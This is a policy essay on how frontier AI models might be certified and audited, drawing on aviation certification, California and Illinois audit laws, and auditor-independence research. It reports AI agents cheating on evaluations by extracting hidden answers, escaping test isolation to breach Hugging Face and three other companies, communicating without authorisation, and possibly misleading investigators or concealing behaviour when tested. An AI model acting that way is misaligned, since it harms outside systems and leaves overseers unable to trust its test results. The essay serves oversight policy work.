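Suppose the law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a test like this. Astra would need them if tested with one harness but not with the other. For a dangerous capability, the better choice would be the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly build, since attackers have no reason to use a neutral one. OpenAI benefited from finding settings that raised its puzzle score, but a developer facing a limit on cyberattack ability would benefit from not finding such settings. The standard would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, as well as the test conditions.

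Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such cases:

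| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. How to score cheating depends on what the test is for. A customer who wants honest programming work would count it as failure, but for a regulator worried about cyberattacks, a model that breaks into the test has demonstrated part of the ability in question. A standard would have to settle the scoring before anyone ran the test, or developers and regulators would argue about it after seeing the results.

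Littlewood and Strigini anticipated a version of this problem. By 2011 cheaper computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but they pointed out that the doubt then shifts to the test harness and the method for deciding whether an answer is correct. A million more trials would have narrowed METR's intervals but would not have settled how to count the cheating.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

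A helmet responds to an impact in the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test, and then even a large sample of test behaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves in service. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

METR found some comfort in Sol's open misbehaviour. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, OpenAI would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR would be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. On this view, a score such as Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test can't show on its own whether the training worked or the model recognised the kind of situation that OpenAI was checking.

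METR concludes that the usual testing before release cannot settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. It found three practices at OpenAI reassuring. The company does not train its models against their chain of thought (the written reasoning they produce before answering), which reduces the pressure to hide intentions there. It also extensively monitors how its own staff use models, and it told METR about internal incidents. A standard could include all three as process requirements, but the evidence that they reduce the risk is still mostly reasoning about why they should work rather than a record of results.

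### A filter that blocks one technique 99% of the time

The Fable 5 case suggests one possible measured requirement. On 12 June 2026, after learning of Amazon's findings, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

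The figure is Anthropic's measurement, not a published legal limit. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. His letter to the company, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, refers to an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". Neither quotation includes a pass mark. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong, but this is a judgement, not a measurement.

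A standards committee could turn the 99% into a requirement, but the standard would need to cover a larger set of attacks, because a classifier trained to stop one technique may not stop another. It would also have to specify how many variations of each attack the testers try and who invents them. If developers knew the attacks in advance, they could train a filter on those and leave the model open to others.

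The committee would also need a limit on false alarms, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic says its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Some of the people affected by false alarms use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The CPSC faced a similar tradeoff when it declined to require a more protective helmet that riders might leave at home.

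A blocking rate also treats every bypass as equally bad. Anthropic tested other models, including older and less capable ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit that Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a way to score the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Its proposal has four criteria:

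- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

A requirement that combined blocking rates with these scores would be more useful than one based on either alone, because an assessor could concentrate on broad, easy jailbreaks and tolerate some narrow ones. But Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on severity. The companies writing the first draft would also have their own products scored.

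### Sorting the content by readiness

Some of what a standard might contain is ready to draft, and some depends on research or political decisions that nobody has completed.

| Readiness | Possible content | Existing material | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to draft | Security controls, incident reporting, test procedure, documentation | ISO/IEC 42001, CAISI guidance | Weak evidence that compliance makes a model safe |
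| Partly ready | Safeguard performance | Developers' tests, draft severity criteria | No agreed set of attacks |
| Not ready | Dangerous-capability thresholds, loss of control, acceptable risk | Developers' safety frameworks, safety cases | No agreed link between test scores and harm |

Security controls are the easiest to specify, because an auditor can check them without knowing how dangerous the model is. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The NIST centre responsible is now called CAISSI and appears to be CAISI renamed. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

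The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, running them on computers that are used once and then discarded, and routing any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should plant decoys to detect agents that exceed their limits, and should check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. A committee could quickly turn most of these into requirements. For example, an auditor can test from inside the network whether the gateway allows only approved destinations.

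Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, and the same document supplies one. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an "SI control incident" is a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator has set. Examples include moving machinery or making payments without authority. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies treat an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so such an attack is not in itself a control incident. That distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a reporting standard should cover both kinds of event, because an operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. Committees would also have to decide what "significant" means.

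A standard could already specify test procedures for the simpler kinds of evaluation. CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers the design and use of automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. A companion report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its likely accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent, according to ExecutiveGov. A standard could also require developers to record the model version, harness, reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. With those records, readers would have known which scores for Astra and Sol they could compare, although neither model would have had a single correct score.

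Keeping test questions secret can prevent developers from training their models on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. A standard could specify the procedure for such tests while a public body holds the questions.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, already covers documentation and internal management. It sets requirements for an AI management system, under which an organisation must adopt policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, monitor the results and correct problems. An outside body can certify that the organisation does so. The certificate applies to the organisation's management rather than to any model, so two certified developers could release models that differ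 greatly in danger. The European Commission found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement. For frontier models, it could serve as little more than a starting point for record-keeping.

Developers' safety frameworks come closer to the hard questions. In them, a company states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do before developing or releasing such a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI. A standard could require every frontier developer to have a framework, name the test for each threshold, and define each threshold clearly enough for an outsider to apply.

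A technical standard could not yet supply the thresholds. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but it could not base that judgement on its own time-horizon measurement. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Experts can reasonably reach a view this way, but a second laboratory could not repeat the method and expect the same result, as it could with a helmet drop test.

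Thresholds also need a baseline. Anthropic's severity criteria rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools people already have. If regulators judged models the same way, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, because every release would raise the baseline for the next. A fixed threshold avoids this, but a regulator might then block a model for an ability that anyone can already get from a free one, which would hurt users and do little for safety. A committee of engineers has no special authority to choose between these policies.

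Loss of control is harder still, because the events are rare and models may recognise a test. Developers can use the October definition of a control incident to count past incidents, but nobody can yet convert those counts into the probability that a more capable model will escape human control. A clean record on known tests would also not resolve METR's concern about concealment.

A safety case can combine this mixed evidence. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, to argue that a model gives amateurs no serious help with cyberattacks, the developer might claim that the model lacks certain skills, that classifiers block requests for the rest, and that staff would notice an attacker who kept trying. An assessor can then challenge the weakest part of the argument, perhaps by asking whether the skills test used a strong enough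 harness. A standard could specify the format now, including a list of assumptions and any evidence against the claim. Littlewood and Strigini would also have the developer state how confident it is, since no one can be certain that a failure rate is below a given limit.

Even a good safety case needs a definition of "acceptably safe". The federal agencies' October practices leave that definition to the developer, whose senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before training starts or resumes. Europe's Code of Practice also lets each developer define the systemic risk it will accept. Littlewood and Strigini argued that when evidence cannot show that a system meets its safety target, society can refuse to use the system or openly accept a less demanding target, and that this choice is social and political. For frontier models, a standards committee could describe the evidence and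 its limits, but legislators or an agency answerable to them would have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

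## What would be certified, and when?

After an agency decides how much risk the public should bear, it must decide what a certificate covers and when a developer needs one. An aircraft type certificate covers a complete design and comes before the first passenger flight. Frontier models don't fit this pattern neatly, because developers can run one model with several sets of safeguards and tools, and they start using the model before the public can.

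### Weights, safeguards, deployment or developer

A certificate could cover a model's weights, the model together with its safeguards, one deployment of the model, or the developer as an organisation. Each has a rough counterpart in aviation.

| Object | Aviation counterpart | What an assessor could check | What the certificate would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Type | What the model can do with its safeguards off | Filters, tools and monitoring |
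| Model with its safeguards | Modified type | How well the whole package resists misuse | The same weights running without the safeguards |
| A particular deployment | Operator, such as an airline | Users, tools, monitoring and response | Theft, and use inside the developer |
| The developer | Design organisation | Security, testing practice and incident response | How dangerous any one model is |

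A model's weights are the easiest thing to define for certification, because a computer can confirm that two files are identical. Testing the weights without safeguards also shows what capabilities a thief would gain. But Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so a certificate for the weights would treat them alike. The FAA similarly issues separate type certificates for aircraft engines, but a certified engine must still be installed in a safe aircraft.

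A certificate for the model with its safeguards would cover something closer to what the public uses. The assessor could test the filters and the model together, much as the FAA examines a modification to an approved design. But developers regularly switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, and the certificate would not cover the model in that state.

There is a good argument for certifying deployments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given deployment context, so without that context there is little to argue about. An assessor who knows the users and tools could define operating conditions, as engineers do for the runway finder. But a developer may have thousands of business customers, so a regulator would need to group their deployments into classes, such as "coding assistants without internet access".

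Approving the developer would cover models that are never released to the public. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the approval would apply equally to a harmless model and a dangerous one from the same company.

A regulator could cover most of what needs certifying by combining two of these objects. It could approve the developer's arrangements for training and testing, then certify each model version with a stated set of safeguards for a stated class of deployments.

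### How *Certified Safe* stages the approvals

*Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) adapts the FAA's type certification process to frontier models. Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, imagines a Federal AI Administration with two main approval gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment.

The process starts with an informal consultation and a report of how much computing power the developer plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ floating-point operations go further. That threshold is ten times the one in Anthropic's proposal, and no known model had reached it when Salvador wrote.

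The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model and training schedule, its safety measures, and the security of every site that will hold the model. It must also forecast the model's abilities at several checkpoints during training. For example, it might predict that the model will solve 35% to 45% of a set of programming problems a third of the way through. If the model solves 60%, the developer has to revise its later forecasts, and the regulator may require stronger security or pause the run. If the developer forecasts too high instead, it pays for precautions it doesn't need.

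While training continues, the regulator writes the model's certification basis, and the developer plans a test for each requirement. Salvador overlaps these steps to save time. After training, the developer runs the tests and argues that the results meet the requirements. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of tests and can add its own. Salvador suggests not telling the developer in advance which tests the regulator will repeat.

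If the model fails a requirement, the developer can ask for approval for a narrower use or retrain the model, but retraining means repeating a large sample of the earlier tests. Salvador says his process regulates the model itself, not the products built on it. But the final document, a "model deployment card", permits only the uses it lists, so in practice his process would certify a model for particular deployments.

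After release, the developer and regulator retest the model as new techniques appear for drawing out its abilities. The developer reports incidents and near-misses. Inspectors check that the safeguards are still in place, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

Salvador wants approval before training because thieves can steal a model as soon as training begins, and because a developer can use a finished model internally without telling anyone. He also expects an approval requirement to encourage more testing, since a company that needs approval for next year's model has a reason to behave well this year.

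He is frank about the weak points. He grades five problems as "deep", meaning that the scheme needs significant further work on them:

- A developer could deploy a model secretly, or substitute a different one for the model it certified.
- Nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements for safe deployment.
- Existing tests can't reliably show that a model meets such requirements.
- The computing threshold becomes less useful over time.
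- The process could slow American developers too much.

The fourth problem is that training is getting cheaper. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities implied by the threshold would cost about $1 million by 2028, down from over $150 million in 2024. A regulator that kept the same threshold would miss dangerous models trained with less computing power and receive applications from many more firms. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but miss more models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

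### Breaches during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents running on these models escaped an environment designed to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

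Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's first account, which mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. In August, OpenAI said the main cause was an internal research model it had never intended to release.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for Anthropic. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research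 prototype. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates the incidents to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments.

A certificate required only at public release would have come too late to prevent these breaches, and OpenAI's research model would never have needed one. Salvador would also require approval for internal use, but developers have to test a model before they can apply. He would have them run dangerous experiments in a protected environment, which is what OpenAI believed it was doing.

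A regulator could also have learned little about the laboratory from an accurate certificate for the public version. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

Inspecting the test environment beforehand would probably have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic's environment was misconfigured, and an inspector who tried to reach the internet from inside it might have succeeded. OpenAI had already tested and validated its environment, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, so a regulator's inspector could easily have approved it too.

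Monitoring during the tests looks more promising. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from this incident.

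Spot checks by a regulator would be a poor substitute for monitoring every run. If each of Anthropic's three incidents took up one run, an inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of the 141,006 would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the intrusions had gone undetected earlier in the year. A useful rule would require automatic monitoring of every run, and inspectors could test the monitor by planting examples for it to catch.

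At OpenAI, a duty to report and stop could have applied earliest of all. One of its teams saw an agent gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the agents' activity was, and OpenAI restarted the tests after making repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs. If the law had required OpenAI to report the first escape and get approval before restarting, someone outside the company would have had a chance to connect the events.

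OpenAI has since adopted rules that a regulator could turn into conditions of approval. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because these rules apply to how the company works, they belong in an approval of the developer. Existing legal duties may not extend this far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for California and EU law, covers externally deployed models but only some risks from internal ones.

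### When a certified model changes

Aircraft change after certification too. The FAA tightened its procedures because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones (FAA, 2000). Small changes had accumulated until some products differed significantly from the original, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

The current rules are in *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. All other design changes are major, apart from special categories for matters such as noise. As with the 737 MAX, the applicant for a major change must show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects.

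A separate test determines which edition of the requirements applies. If the FAA finds a change significant, the applicant generally has to meet the current requirements instead of older ones. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. The most extensive changes need a new type certificate.

Two parts of this system would transfer well to AI. One is the question about assumptions, which an assessor could answer without an agreed measure of how much a model has changed. The other is the FAA's practice of considering each change together with earlier relevant ones. Suppose a developer updates a model 20 times, and each update raises the rate of harmful answers by 5%. No single update looks alarming, but after 20 the rate is about 2.7 times the original. Developers should compare each new version with the one the regulator certified,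 as well as with the previous version.

The pace would transfer less well. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier in under three weeks, and a long review would have kept the weaker one in place. Salvador proposes that developers notify the regulator of such fixes and repeat a sample of tests while the model stays in use. That is sensible for an urgent repair, but the developer should have to finish the remaining tests by a deadline, because fixing one problem may cause another.

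Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If a certificate allows fine-tuning, the original tests should include versions that testers have deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. Without those tests, each customer's version would need its own assessment.

Aviation regulators are still working out how to classify changes to certified products. In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026), an FAA advisory group, recommended updating the examples in the agency's guidance. In December 2024 it had asked for more time to prepare them. An AI regulator would start without the past cases that aviation regulators have.

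### A coding model gets a web browser

Suppose a regulator has certified a model to write and run code in a workspace with no internet access. The developer then wants to give the model a browser so it can open web pages and submit forms. The weights stay the same, so a certificate for the weights alone would require no new tests.

Under rules like the FAA's, giving the model the ability to affect outside systems would be a major change. It would also be a significant one, because the original assessment assumed a closed workspace. Adding a calculator that only returns numbers would probably be a minor change.

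| Evidence | Test again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and security of the stored weights | No | The browser does not affect them |
| Tests of the model's knowledge without tools | No, if the weights are identical | The old results still hold |
| Help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Yes, with the browser | The model can look up what it does not know |
| Staying within the user's instructions | Yes, in full | A mistake can now harm outsiders |
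| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages | Yes, as a new test | The workspace had no web pages |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Yes | Staff must be able to see and stop actions on the web |

Old results on staying within instructions need particular care once the model has a browser. Suppose the model tried to exceed its task in one job in 10,000, and those attempts failed inside the closed workspace. If customers give it a million jobs a day with the browser, it could make 100 unauthorised attempts on outside systems every day. The regulator might now want a limit of one in 100,000. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing that the model meets this limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Automated tests make that many trials feasible, but the trials need to resemble real jobs.

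The regulator might also need to set new requirements, like the FAA's special conditions. Salvador gives the example of a model that is found during training to be able to navigate the internet. The regulator could require it to respect robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should avoid.

Somebody still has to decide which changes are major, and the developer would have a reason to call the browser a small extension of an existing feature. Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of speed trim for much the same reason. A regulator could reduce the temptation to understate changes by listing some that are always major, including access to the internet, payments or physical equipment. OpenAI may already make similar judgements in Europe, where it must revise its model reports if new integrations increase risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases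 Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When the FAA finds that an approved design is unsafe and needs to change, the certificate holder must submit a correction and, once it is approved, make the data available to operators. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep the old version and remove its safeguards. Revoking the certificate might stop law-abiding companies from using the model, but criminals could continue to use it.

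Approval before publication is the last reliable control on open-weight models. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the filters and fine-tune away the refusals. They would also need to leave a margin for better tools, because the model will still be available when those tools appear. A certificate that depends on the developer's monitoring would be meaningless for copies running on other people's computers, because the developer can't monitor them.

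This standard would be much stricter than the one for a hosted model, and it could keep useful models from researchers and small firms. It would also achieve less if similar weights were already available from another country. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the July breach. A regulator should therefore ask how much a release would add to what people can already download, and keep fixed limits for the most dangerous abilities.

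### Is approval before training worth the burden?

Critics can object that requiring approval before training burdens research on the basis of weak evidence. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the regulator would have to rely on forecasts, and if these were wrong it could delay a harmless experiment or approve a dangerous one. Developers can estimate general performance from the computing power and data they plan to use, but Salvador accepts that these estimates may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

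Delay could also hurt developers. Salvador himself observes that no company's lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year. To show that approval gets faster with experience, he notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But an 11-month wait would use up nearly all of a one-year lead.

Salvador replies that few projects would cross the threshold at first, and that his process overlaps with work developers already do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* supports the second point, since developers' policies typically include evaluations during training. He also accepts that the scheme might at first require approval only before release, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves.

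The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for control during training and testing, but do little to strengthen the case for forecasts. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Monitoring might have revealed this, but a forecast of test scores would not have. A regulator can also check whether a monitor is running without predicting the model's capabilities.

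Weak controls can also slow research. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay.

The better-supported version of approval before training is therefore narrower than Salvador's. A regulator would approve a developer's containment, monitoring and incident response, inspect them regularly, and require only notice of each large training run. It could require permission for individual runs only from developers that had failed an inspection or whose previous model had far exceeded its forecasts.

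## Who would examine the models, and who would check the examiners?

An examiner who inspects a developer's containment or tests its models needs expertise in frontier AI, access to the company and some independence from it. Few organisations have all three. Most private evaluators see only what the developer chooses to show them, and some also depend on it for money or computing power.

METR's investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to a company's models), which OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading them at one a minute would take a person about 29 working weeks, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".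 A version of Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

Evaluators know that a developer could refuse free credits to an investigator it distrusts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. However, free credits do not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

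Secrecy makes it harder to check the examiners' work. Publishing a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of a prompt that defeats its safeguards, could be dangerous. Outsiders may therefore see only the conclusion, and someone with permission to read the evidence has to judge whether it supports that conclusion.

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about who may examine AI. SB 813 lets the state designate expert evaluators, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. Neither requires developers to have an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 expressly rules out interpreting it as an audit requirement.

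Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system, have staff with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are not controlled by the company they assess. This accreditation is voluntary for evaluators. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons that include poor cybersecurity and misleading audit reports.

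The law does not supply a common test, so each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. When the agency writes its criteria, it considers existing standards and must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but they would help set the criteria for the examiners of their own companies' models.

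Every year, each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The law does not require the summary to include findings about particular models. An IVO may withhold sensitive details from the documents it provides, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. For example, it might check whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A red team that tests a model for dangerous abilities without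 assessing compliance with state law seems to fall outside the definition.

Registration is much easier to obtain than designation. The auditor supplies its contact details, any qualifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the state declares that registration is not an endorsement. Once registered, the auditor must assign people with the necessary skills and follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist, though many of those needed for frontier models don't.

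The independence rules are more specific:

- An auditor must decline an audit if a financial, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the developer.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit.
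- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

The enacted version of AB 1405 bars auditors from joining the company they audit only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could accept a job there as soon as it ends. An earlier version extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards instead.

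Under AB 1405, the audit report also goes to the developer. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years but does not have to publish the report or give the state a copy. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, which matters because outsiders would rarely see enough to make a complaint.

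### An audit as evidence in court

Developers still have some reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also hurt a developer that ignored the auditor's warning about the flaw behind the harm.

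An earlier version of the bill, included in the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a presumption that a developer certified by a private body had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to rebut. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted wording offers developers much less, which weakens both incentives.

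BSA, a software industry association, opposed the bills. It argued that policymakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern verifiers, and that SB 813 could favour particular methods too early. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group also feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. The concern about methods is reasonable, since evaluators still disagree about how to run and interpret tests. But a state that waited until it needed audits would find few people qualified to do them.

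Governor Gavin Newsom soon decided that the laws' timetable was too slow. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. He did not move the date on which unregistered audits become illegal, so the registry could be open for about 13 months while unregistered auditors continued to work.

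### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois, unlike California, will require major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), in July.

The auditor reports only on whether developers comply with safety frameworks they wrote themselves, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. But the audit could still catch a company that promises to monitor every test run and then leaves the monitor off.

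A Massachusetts bill described in the same article would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI has supported a narrower version. Three evaluations a year would keep up with new releases better than one audit, but would require far more examiners who can test a model rather than check records.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
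|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Designation of expert evaluators | Registration of auditors | Audits of frontier developers |
| Must the examiner take part? | No | Yes, from 2029, to sell covered audits | Developers need an independent auditor |
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |

### What happens when a factory chooses its auditor?

All of these laws allow the company to choose and pay its examiner, or at least do not rule this out. SB 813 permits fees at reasonable market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a pass. An auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract if it fails the developer.

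Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually direct evidence on this problem. The state required plants with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years.

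The experimenters randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new arrangements. These plants could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, chosen at random, soon after the visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

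Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors working under the new arrangements were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

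Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly at the plants where somebody other than the plant assigned and paid them, so incompetence cannot explain most of the false readings. Requiring auditors to be qualified would have prevented few false readings.

The experimenters introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. They also had a clear quantity to measure, and a second engineer could check the first reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Two capable teams testing the same AI model, however, can legitimately reach different results, so repeat checks of AI evaluations would have to look for missing work, undisclosed changes and unsupported conclusions, as well as different scores.

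Random assignment would also be less effective with so few developers. If three evaluators were qualified to examine six companies, each would examine the same company about once every three years, and might still hesitate to offend a company it would soon examine again. Central payment would still help, because the developer could not punish a harsh report by withholding the next fee.

### Credit ratings before 2008

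As in the arrangement that the experimenters replaced, a company issuing a bond usually chose and paid the credit rating agency that judged its risk of default. Defenders of this arrangement expected the agencies to protect their reputations, because investors would ignore ratings they did not trust.

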